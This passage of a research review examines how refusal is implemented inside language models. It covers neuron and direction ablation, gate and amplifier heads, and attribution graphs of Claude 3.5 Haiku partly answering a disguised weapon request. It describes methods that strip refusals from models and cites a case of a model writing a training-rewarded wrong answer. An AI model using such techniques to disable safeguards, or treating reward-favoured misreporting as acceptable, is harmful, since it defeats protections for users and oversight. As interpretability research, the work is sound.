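They attribute the second and third layers to pretraining. If they are right, the refusal template is thin in that few components carry it, but removing it does not leave plain compliance. This complicates the opposition view, which predicts that the base model's preferred continuation returns when refusal is switched off. That prediction would hold here only if the base model responded to harmful requests with warnings.

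That is possible, since recent pretraining data contain plenty of cautious text. In a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal gap was already about 4 in the base version, compared with about 16 after post-training. But Liu and colleagues did not test the base version of Qwen3-4B. The aligned model's ordinary refusals also contain the warnings, often as the second sentence, so safety training may have taught both the template and the warning. The ablation also left more than a third of the refusal gap in place, so some of what remained may be refusal training that the method didn't reach.

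A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict the low count of harmful answers. On the original prompts, switching off the 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into what Liu and colleagues call compliance, and switching off 1,000 turned all 14. At a rate of 12 in 14, over 400 of the AdvBench responses should have been compliant, instead of three. Liu and colleagues do not reconcile these results. The most likely explanation is that the two tests count different things. The smaller one used only the first 60 tokens and recorded whether a refusal had become compliance, apparently with no separate category for warnings. Its rate of 86% is close to the 80% of AdvBench responses that changed form. "Compliance" in the smaller test may therefore mostly mean that the stock refusal was missing, although some of the 12 answers could have been harmful. If switching off 1,000 neurons really did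 make all 14 responses compliant, the third layer is less durable than Liu and colleagues suggest.

Other evidence suggests that models do not always give warnings when their refusals are suppressed. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) switched off a larger group, 0.1% of the neurons, chosen by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 87% to 2%. Across eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the refusal rate after ablation ranged from 2% to 58%, and the text stayed fluent.

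Herring and colleagues counted refusals by keywords, so a warning without a stock phrase could pass as an answer. They also had another language model rate the responses for harm. Refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models, but harm ratings rose by an average of only 6% and 31%, respectively. Most of the lost refusals in Llama therefore did not become effective harmful answers. Many more did in Qwen, so it is hard to generalize from the near-zero compliance of Qwen3-4B to the whole family.

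The same search in the matching base models found neurons in the same late layers. Switching them off or doubling their activity changed the content of the text but never produced a refusal, so these neurons don't control whether the model refuses before post-training.

### When training works against a habit

Liu and colleagues applied their score to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, changing the pairs of prompts and the words that define the gap. Switching off the neurons it identified had an effect on only two behaviours, refusal and resistance to flattery (the model's readiness to contradict a user who states something false). The gap for resistance to flattery fell by 80%. The method also produced a list of 50 neurons for each of the other six behaviours, but switching them off had no effect. These behaviours were choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, starting to reason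 step by step, recognising mathematics, calling tools and writing code.

They propose that a base model tends to go along with whatever it reads, so post-training has to oppose this tendency to get the model to refuse or disagree. In what they call an opposition circuit, the residual stream carries the pretrained tendency and a small set of neurons counteracts it. Removing those neurons should bring the tendency back. Behaviours that training merely continues or refines, such as the choice of language, depend on attention spread through the network, so no small group of neurons controls them.

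This is the most explicit version of the opposition view in the literature on neurons, and the contrast between two behaviours and six is striking. But Liu and colleagues judged which behaviours oppose pretraining without measuring the habit in a base model, and their judgements are inconsistent. Their summary of the eight behaviours lists tool use as unopposed, while their discussion says it opposes pretraining but works through attention. To handle such cases, they add a second condition, that the opposition must be concentrated in feed-forward neurons. This nearly restates the result, since ablating neurons can only work where neurons carry the behaviour.

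The flattery experiments also show that one group of neurons can make a model both give in to users and correct them. In Qwen3.5-2B, switching off 20 neurons stopped the model from abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, which it had done on 36.7% of 30 questions. Switching off ten neurons also cut the rate at which it corrected false claims in a user's first message from 51.5% to zero on 200 questions, while doubling their activity raised it to 88%. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons make the model second-guess whatever it has just read, including its own correct answer. Training may have strengthened this tendency to oppose agreement, but the neurons do not simply resist flattery.

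One response from the ablated model resembles the refusal result. When the model was asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, its response began by agreeing but then gave the correct capitals, London for the United Kingdom and Paris for France. The ablation had changed the opening but left the model's knowledge intact. The model corrected itself within a few tokens, unlike after a forced opening to a harmful answer.

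The neuron account works best for Qwen. In the comparison across families, switching off 50 neurons cut the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not reduce it in Gemma-2-9B. To predict such differences, Liu and colleagues use the ratio of what the last layer adds along d to what already reaches that layer. Across 13 models, a higher ratio generally went with a larger effect, but the ratio is an imperfect predictor. In another comparison, Qwen2.5-14B had a ratio of 0.23 and lost 58% of its gap, while Llama-3.2-3B had a ratio of 0.62 and lost 34%.

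The first word also matters less in some models than in others. Liu and colleagues tested 16 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. By their measure, the model complied with none of them when neurons selected at the first token of a refusal were switched off, but with 14 when the neurons were selected at the third token. A method based on the first word can therefore miss a refusal determined slightly later.

In Gemma-2-9B, neurons in earlier layers seem to carry a refusal signal, but attention cancels it before it reaches the output. The model also has extra normalising steps after its layers, which make the simple formula for a neuron's push inaccurate. Despite the lack of any effect here, the model's refusals can be changed by other means. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) studied the instruction-tuned version using features, which are patterns in the residual stream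 that a separately trained network extracts. Removing 250 features linked to harmful content in a middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%. The same kind of removal in a late layer turned first-person refusals into third-person warnings, much as in Qwen3-4B.

That late intervention also made the model somewhat more compliant, so it changed more than the wording. A second experiment better separates the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova added a direction associated with harmful requests while the model was refusing to reveal its hidden instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it used safety words such as "harmful" and "illegal" about four times as often. Adding random directions had no such effect. The study used only ten prompts, but it suggests that the wording can change while the decision stays the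 same.

### A gate and its amplifiers

The neurons in Qwen3-4B act late, so an earlier part of the model must send them a signal that a request is harmful. Liu and colleagues suspect attention, because that is where they could detect weight changes between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Greg Frank, a researcher at MACE AI, has examined this earlier step.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, separates detecting a topic, routing it to a way of responding, and producing the response. The study uses Chinese political censorship because a model often knows the facts but declines to state them. Simple classifiers could tell political questions from controls perfectly in all nine models. This is weak evidence, because in Qwen3-8B they did equally well at separating food from technology and at learning randomly shuffled labels. In a better test, Frank trained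 the classifiers on five political topics and tried them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was 94% to 100%, so the models do represent political sensitivity in general. But the models responded very differently, with refusals, slanted answers or plain facts. Frank concludes that post-training mainly determines what a model does with a topic it has detected.

In a later study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looks for the parts that do this, using political censorship and refusal of harmful requests as test cases. Frank proposes a two-stage mechanism. An attention head in a middle layer, called the gate, reads the detected content and writes a signal to the residual stream. Later heads, called amplifiers, respond to that signal by strengthening the push towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate is in layer 17 and the main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23.

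The gate is easy to overlook because it accounts for less than 1% of the direct contributions to the refusal logits. Frank finds it with an interchange test, which patches activations in both directions between a sensitive prompt and a control with the same structure. The test measures how likely the model is to write the ordinary answer it gave to the control. A head is a candidate for the gate if its activity is shown to be both necessary and sufficient for some of the difference between the two prompts, and a candidate amplifier if its activity is shown only to be necessary.

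Across 120 pairs of prompts, the joint effect of the gate in Qwen3-8B was about 41 times what chance would produce for the best of the ten heads tested. The absolute effect was small, as replacing the gate's activity closed 1.1% of the difference between the sensitive and control prompts, compared with 3.4% for the gate in Phi-4-mini and 8.4% for the one in Gemma-2-2B. Frank chose the ten heads beforehand and did not run this test on the other 1,142.

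To test whether the gate drives the amplifiers, Frank switched it off and measured how much each later head still contributed to refusal. In Qwen3-8B, five of the six later heads contributed less. In a smaller check on the same model, removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by about 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths, so the amplifiers evidently receive most of their input from elsewhere. In Phi-4-mini, the strongest amplifier contributed slightly more without the gate, which is hard to reconcile with a simple chain from gate to amplifier.

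The effect on actual responses confirms that the gate does not control refusal by itself. People who did not know which heads Frank had changed judged 33 responses from Phi-4-mini in each condition.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in the main amplifier's layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
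| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Refusal in this model depends on heads in several layers, and no single layer is indispensable. But the gate alone can sometimes be enough to cause a refusal. When Frank encoded harmful requests so that the gate no longer responded normally, Phi-4-mini stopped refusing. Restoring the gate's usual activity brought back refusals in 58 of 120 cases, by an automated count. A similar experiment in Qwen3-8B restored none, even with ten heads. In Gemma-2-2B, changing whole groups of heads only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29.

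### Why one head says less in a larger model

Frank also screened nine other models, bringing the total to twelve, from six developers and with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four pairs of models, each from a single family, let us compare sizes. The middle column shows the largest effect of disrupting a single head, measured as the average gain in log probability per token of the ordinary answer. The last column shows how much of the difference between sensitive and control prompts was closed by the best interchange, which sometimes involved a different head.

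| Models compared | Disrupting one head | Interchanging one head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

In the Qwen2.5 pair, disrupting one head has less than a fiftieth of the effect in the larger model that it has in the smaller one. The larger model's refusal mechanism could still be as strong, with its signal spread across more heads. If ten heads equally share a signal that one head carried in a small model, losing one removes only a tenth of it, even if the other nine don't compensate. None of the ten would seem to matter when tested one at a time, much as in Phi-4-mini.

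An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes*, published by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes interchange as the only reliable audit at scale. The table gives some evidence that interchange is more reliable in larger models, but its two columns use different scales. Interchange also changes one head at a time, and at 72 billion parameters it closes just 1.3% of the difference. It can identify a candidate head without showing how much the whole group contributes.

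The earlier abstract also reports the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in all twelve models. The revised paper claims the full pattern for only three and describes the heads in the other nine as candidates. The revised claim is safer because in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-72B, the best interchange candidate is in the last layer, where there are no later heads for it to trigger. In Llama-3.3-70B, two search methods found different heads, and the one with the larger effect failed the sufficiency test.

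### Gates and competition

A gate could be a simple switch that leaves the unused pathway idle, with no competition between the two. The circuit Frank describes is less simple, because other components may be adding to the logits of an answer while the amplifiers add to those of a refusal. As with the heads that Deng and colleagues sorted, that alone is not evidence that a pretrained mechanism keeps pushing towards compliance while the model refuses.

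Frank reports one result that points towards such a mechanism rather than an idle pathway. Among the attention heads whose contributions changed when requests were encoded, one group pushed towards refusal and another pushed against it. The more the leading head of the first group contributed to refusal, the more the leading head of the second worked against it (correlation −0.86).

The second group might instead keep the refusal signal from growing too strong. In Qwen3-8B, one head after the gate contributed more to refusal when the gate was off, so the gate normally limits that head's contribution. Some opposition to refusal may therefore come from the refusal circuit itself rather than from a separate tendency to continue text.

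Frank's experiments also begin with complete prompts, before the model has written any of its answer, so they do not test the gate on a response that has already started to comply. A direct test would hold the gate's activity fixed while varying how natural the preceding text makes compliance. If refusal still weakened as compliance became more natural, something other than a change in the gate's activity would have to be the cause. The same measurement in the base model could show whether that influence existed before safety training.

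## Competing pathways traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The opposition view's most distinctive claim is about responses that have already started to comply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) follows one such response almost word by word. The response came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given a disguised request for dangerous instructions, the model partly answered, then refused to continue.

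### Building an attribution graph

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a wiring diagram made of neurons is hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers using units that are easier to interpret, called features. The training penalises both errors in the imitation and having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Many stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas, or promote a particular output word.

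The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for the neurons. In tests on a smaller language model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on texts from which the researchers had removed the easiest predictions. They therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add an error term wherever its values differ from the original's, and they use the original's attention patterns, held fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

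Fixing the attention patterns makes the effect of one feature on another linear:

link from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

A feature's incoming links add up to its total input. An input of 6, for example, might come from +5 from one feature, +3 from a second and −2 from a third. An attribution graph shows the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, the possible outputs and the links between them. Pruning the graph typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

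When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so this is only a hypothesis about the original model. To check it, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigns to one feature over another and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. But the two models' responses diverge as a disturbance spreads through the layers, so long chains of links need the most checking.

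### A refusal that came a sentence late

The team first traced how the model refused a plain request for the same instructions. Features for the weapon, together with the request's verb, activated features for making the weapon. These activated a general cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which raised the logit of "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals.

In the disguised version, the model had to work out the weapon's name. It wrote the name correctly, but the graph suggests that it did so without combining the parts of the word into a representation of the weapon. Several groups of features each supported one part, and their effects added up only in the logits. Without a representation of the weapon, nothing could trigger a refusal before the first word.

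Once the name was part of the text, features for the weapon became active, but the refusal features still barely responded. The two most relevant ones reached about 30% and 10% of their level in the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model was representing a weapon and a request for instructions without connecting them. They tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon at the position of its name, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. The features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse at once. Features that respond to the weapon's name more generally had a much weaker effect and did not raise the probability of refusing above 6% at any strength.

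The model made the missing connection when it began its answer by restating the request, which it seems to have done through simple copying and grammar. At the end of the restatement, the features for making the weapon were about 80% as active as they were for the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies from this point on, one to refuse and one to finish the explanation.

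At that point the model had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal with the next word. Raising the logit of "I", the word that would have begun the refusal, by about 3 would have increased that chance to about 50%. With a slightly different disguise, the model was very likely to refuse at the same point.

Slightly further on, the most likely next word named an ingredient, at 56% probability. But in about 30% of completions from there, the model avoided complying, for instance by ending the sentence with a statement that it would not give specifics. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%, which covers only refusals that begin immediately, because the 30% covers whole completions. Even so, it suggests that grammar is more of an obstacle to breaking off abruptly than to refusing, since the model quite often refused when it could do so by finishing the sentence.

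Once the model had named the first ingredient, that route was mostly closed. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each later position by hand and found that the model was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the clause or sentence ended. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests and features that mark a new sentence together promoted a word signalling a change of course, and the model declined to give details.

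The sentence break's exact role is unclear. Another group of refusal features made the word that signalled a change of course less likely and a blunt refusal beginning with "I" more likely. When the team switched off the new-sentence features and kept attention fixed, the model mostly gave the blunt refusal. When they let attention change in response, it kept complying. The break therefore seems to help refusal mainly by altering attention, which is held fixed in the graph.

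This case supports the opposition view's third condition, that both tendencies act on the same input, more directly than benchmark success rates can. The team traced refusal through features and interventions, but inferred the tendency toward coherence largely from output probabilities. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further, describing many features that "pressure" the model to complete a sentence it has begun. The published case doesn't show grammar features suppressing refusal features, so it fits equally well with the weaker form of the view, which doesn't require such suppression.

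The selection view has more trouble explaining this result. If a compliant opening implies a compliant character, the evidence for that character was strongest at the end of the sentence, which is where the model stopped complying. A defender of the view could reply that a cautious person who has said too much also tends to stop between sentences.

### When coherence sustains a refusal

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a companion case in the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of early findings that Anthropic compares to remarks at a lab meeting. They had disguised the same request in another way, and the model refused it. They expected the graph to resemble the one for the plain request, but it contained no features specific to making the weapon. Features for the weapon connected directly to features for harmful requests, and the verb contributed little.

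If that was right, a harmless verb should have made no difference. Chen and Lindsey changed the question to how to detect the weapon, and the model refused again, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create one. It answered the harmless question both when they asked it plainly and when they used the disguise from the first case.

They then traced the word "creating". The model had already begun a sentence saying that it does not provide advice about something, and the sentence needed an object. According to the graph, features for the weapon and features for refusing jointly supplied one, since creating a weapon is a plausible thing to refuse. Two interventions support this reading:

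| Features suppressed | How the sentence ended |
|---|---|
| Those for naming the weapon | With a different activity that the model does normally refuse, unrelated to weapons |
| Those for the assistant refusing | With an accurate description of the harmless question |

In the second case, the model still declined to give advice after the researchers suppressed its refusal features, because the opening words of the sentence were already in place. Chen and Lindsey conclude that grammatical coherence "cuts both ways". It led the model to finish a sentence of a harmful answer in the first case and a mistaken refusal in the second.

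The tendency to continue text favours neither complying nor refusing, as in the base models that Qi and colleagues tested. This is a good reason not to equate it with a drive towards harm, and it also suggests a test of what Deng and colleagues call continuation heads. If those heads support coherence in general, switching them off partway through a refusal should make the refusal less stable. If the refusal becomes firmer, the heads favour compliance instead.

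Coherence doesn't explain why the model began to refuse the harmless question. When Chen and Lindsey traced back from the early features for harmful requests, they mostly reached error terms. They speculate that the altered text resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. Their account of competition during a response rests on one disguised prompt that succeeded and a few variants of it. A small change to that prompt made the model refuse at a point where it otherwise had a 5% chance of refusing, so the probabilities are of little use for estimating how often such recoveries happen.

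Error terms can hide an entire mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a garbled request for malicious software, where they could not trace the refusal back to its source because nearly all the nodes on the garbled text were error terms. The graphs also show only active features. In the partial-compliance case, the researchers most wanted to know why the refusal features stayed inactive after the model had written the weapon's name. The graph could not show this, so they investigated it by comparing prompts and intervening.

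The team also did not trace a base model through the same text. Pretraining should teach copying and grammar, so the pathways towards compliance probably survived from it, but this has not been established. Claude 3.5 Haiku has also long been superseded, and later models have had different and often much longer post-training, which could have changed either set of competing pathways.

### Opposing signals in the same attention heads

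*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the gap in explaining attention. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on a score computed from the residual streams at the current position and the earlier one. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Some pairs raise attention and others lower it. Kamath and colleagues used this to explain, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. Certain heads attend to the option marked by a "correct" feature, and they attend to it more strongly when the context calls for an answer.

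Purvi Goel and colleagues then applied the method to a form of withholding in the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions they gave it. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The feature for a correct answer was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model generally had the information but failed to use it.

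Goel and colleagues traced the failure to two competing influences on the same heads. The usual pairing of features drew attention to the correct option. A second pairing, between a feature for refusing and offering an alternative and features for detecting harm, pushed attention away from it. Invented scores show how this works:

| | Score of correct option | Score of wrong option |
|---|---|---|
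| Ordinary question | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful intent stated | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong option made to seem harmful too | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Suppressing the one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option restored it to 81%, which would be hard to explain if the model had simply lost track of the facts. However, suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers and features, so that suppressing one is not enough.

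This is a clearer case of opposition than the partial answer, because both signals are visible and they meet in identified heads. The base model answered every question correctly whether or not the user stated a harmful intent, so the second influence must have started affecting the model's answers during post-training. Goel and colleagues don't know whether post-training built the mechanism or extended one that the base model already had. The first influence is a procedure for answering questions, which is much narrower than a tendency to continue text.

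### Evidence from newer models and methods

Transcoder adapters are a related technique for building graphs of only the difference between a base model and a tuned one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies them to a reasoning model that interrupts its own work with "Wait". Features added by tuning made the largest contributions to that word, while the base model's parameters seemed to help by copying earlier interruptions. So new and inherited computation can support the same change of course. The study concerns reasoning, but a similar graph of a late refusal would provide the comparison between base and tuned models that the Haiku case lacks.

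*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces how steering, an artificial push against refusal, spreads through a model. Steering cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. Refusals still fell to 9.4% when the researchers let the steering spread through only a selected 4% of the possible links, and blocking those links removed the effect. A random set of links of the same size transmitted nothing. A small part of the network can therefore carry a change large enough to switch refusal off, but the paper does not identify that part as the circuit behind ordinary refusals.

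The closest evidence for a newer production model comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines Claude Sonnet 4.5 among others. Its method estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. When the researchers forced the model to begin a response that went against its preferences, "but" appeared among these words, although the model had not written it. Such signs were weak or absent in the base model. An objection can therefore be present inside the model while it continues the text without expressing it, much as in the sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish.

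The researchers also suppressed all the internal states that their method picks out. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Fluent continuation may depend on processing that is more automatic than the processing behind the objection, which would help explain why a model can represent a reason to stop and still keep writing. The experiment did not test whether strengthening the unwritten "but" would produce a refusal.

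Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a different kind of conflict, in which the model worked out during training that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. It corrected itself repeatedly, then gave 48 as its final answer. The training data had wrongly rewarded 48. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. Training had added a response without removing the computation that contradicted it, which is how refusal works on the opposition view. Anthropic often saw such episodes on problems with incorrect labels, but did not see them in ordinary pilot use.

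## What base and aligned models represent in common

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and refuse because of it. Pretraining could supply much of both abilities, since ordinary text describes crimes and dangers and shows many people declining to help with them. Safety training may then only need to connect or strengthen parts the base model already has. Researchers have looked for these parts by giving harmful requests to base models and comparing their internal activity with that of their aligned versions.

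### Refusals by base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests, each presented as a user's message to an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

These refusals could come from ChatGPT. After OpenAI released it in November 2022, people posted its answers online, and later pretraining data may include many of them. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, date from after the release. Readers who commented on the study pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Alibaba had added instruction data to the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. The term "base model" applies only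 loosely to models pretrained in these ways.

LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT came out. It also refused about half of the harmful requests. In reply to the comments, Kissane tried Pythia 12B, a model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. It refused 13% of the requests, but refused all of them when the preceding text described the assistant as helpful and polite. Chat transcripts therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The commenters suggested that assistants in ordinary writing often refuse harmful instructions, and that a base model would probably predict fewer refusals from a henchman. This explanation fits the selection view.

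Transcripts may still explain the style of the newer models' refusals. Many refusals by the Qwen and Gemma base models read like those of a chat model. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, a chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. When the researchers pushed LLaMA 1 towards refusing, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Many of Pythia's refusals were similar.

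A high refusal count can therefore reflect incompetence rather than caution, since a model that can barely write a language will rarely write anything harmful in it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme example in Hausa. Before fine-tuning, the model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts, but a second model rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality. The first model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

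Later measurements of refusal in base models vary widely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base version rarely refused, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly everything in the test.

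Small changes to the text can produce differences as large as these within one model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests after one opening, and to 42.4% after an opening that used the same word with different punctuation and spacing. In an example with the safer opening, the model reasoned before it responded, planning an explanation for a harmless programming question but identifying an unsafe request as serious and illegal. An opening with an apology made it refuse harmless requests as well.

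So a base model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and respond accordingly, but whether it does so depends heavily on the preceding text. Much of what safety training does could be making this behaviour reliable.

Developers can also put refusals into pretraining deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, this cut the success rate of attacks on a model from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a second version. Refusal in such models comes partly from pretraining, so comparing the pretrained model with its chat version does not isolate the effect of safety training.

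### How researchers compute a refusal direction

Counting refusals cannot show whether a base model and its chat version refuse by the same means. Most studies of that question use a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. At each layer and token position, they then subtracted one average from the other:

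r = average activity on harmful instructions − average activity on harmless instructions

Doing this subtraction at five formatting tokens in each of 32 layers gives 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested each one on further instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much. This selection matters because the subtraction alone finds whatever distinguishes the two sets of instructions, which might be their subject or tone.

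To remove the direction, they subtract the part of the residual stream x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. If the stream were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). They remove the part of the stream along r̂ at every layer and token, so no later component of the model can restore it. To induce refusal, they add r to the stream at a single layer.

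Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga when the direction was added, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also found that the chat model's direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding base model. This is better evidence than a classifier trained on the base model would provide, because a classifier can separate almost any two groups, as Frank's experiments with shuffled labels showed. The direction came from the chat model, so nobody had fitted it to the base model's activity.

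A base model might represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without using it to refuse. To test this, Kissane and colleagues added a refusal direction to the base models' activations. Whether the direction came from the base model or its chat version, the base models then refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and many more harmless ones than before. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, removing either direction nearly eliminated refusals. The team concluded that in these two families, chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that already exists in the base model.

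In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing either direction hardly changed how often the base model refused. In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction reduced refusals but removing the base model's did not, so chat training may have added a new mechanism. The age of LLaMA 1's training data may not be the reason for the difference, because LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction.

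### Moving a direction the other way

Du and colleagues took the most effective direction from each base model and tried it on the chat model. The table gives the share of requests that the chat model refused.

| Chat model and test | Unchanged | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direction removed, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, direction removed, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
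| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, direction removed, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direction added, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, direction added, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, direction added, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This fits Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction eliminated most refusals, even though adding it had a much weaker effect than adding the chat model's own.

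The results for Gemma seem to contradict those of Kissane and colleagues, who used the same pair of models, because the two tests measure different things. Moving the chat model's direction into the base model tests whether the base model already makes the distinction that the chat model uses to refuse. The reverse transfer tests whether the chat model still depends on the direction that was most effective in the base model.

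An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests differs by (8, 1), where the first number reflects subject matter and the second a concept of harm. Safety training then ties refusal to the second number alone, so the chat model's direction is (0, 1). The chat model's direction also separates the two kinds of request in the base model, provided the harm signal varies little within each kind. But the base model's direction points almost entirely along the subject matter, so its cosine with the chat model's direction is only 0.12, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Removing the base model's direction from the chat model would leave about 98% of the harm signal in place.

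Prompt format may explain some of the poor transfer. Du and colleagues presented requests to the Qwen base and chat models in nearly the same format, and removal transferred best for Qwen. The formats differed more for Llama and Gemma, and the two Llama directions came from different token positions. The Llama base model's direction was also poor, since removing it from the base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%.

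Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and the model refused 85% of harmless requests. When they removed that direction instead, the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. In this model, the inherited direction is therefore sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it. Removing the fine-tuned model's own direction lowered refusals only to 79%, whereas the same operation almost eliminated them in Meta's final chat model.

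*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found a similar pattern in the OLMo checkpoints, which come from a single line of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model already had a direction that influences refusal, and it was close to the final model's. Removing this direction had a substantially larger effect in the later checkpoints. The removal had almost no effect in the base model, but the base model rarely refuses anyway, so this does not prove that it lacked the relevant concept.

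Post-training seems to change a model's representation of facts and truth less than its representation of refusal, as one would expect if it targets refusal. Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the Llama chat model, classifiers based on the base model's direction and classifiers based on the chat model's own differed in accuracy by at most four percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction flipped the chat model's answers between true and false about as effectively as using its own direction. Base and chat models also stored facts in nearly the same places.

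### Features that appear in only one model

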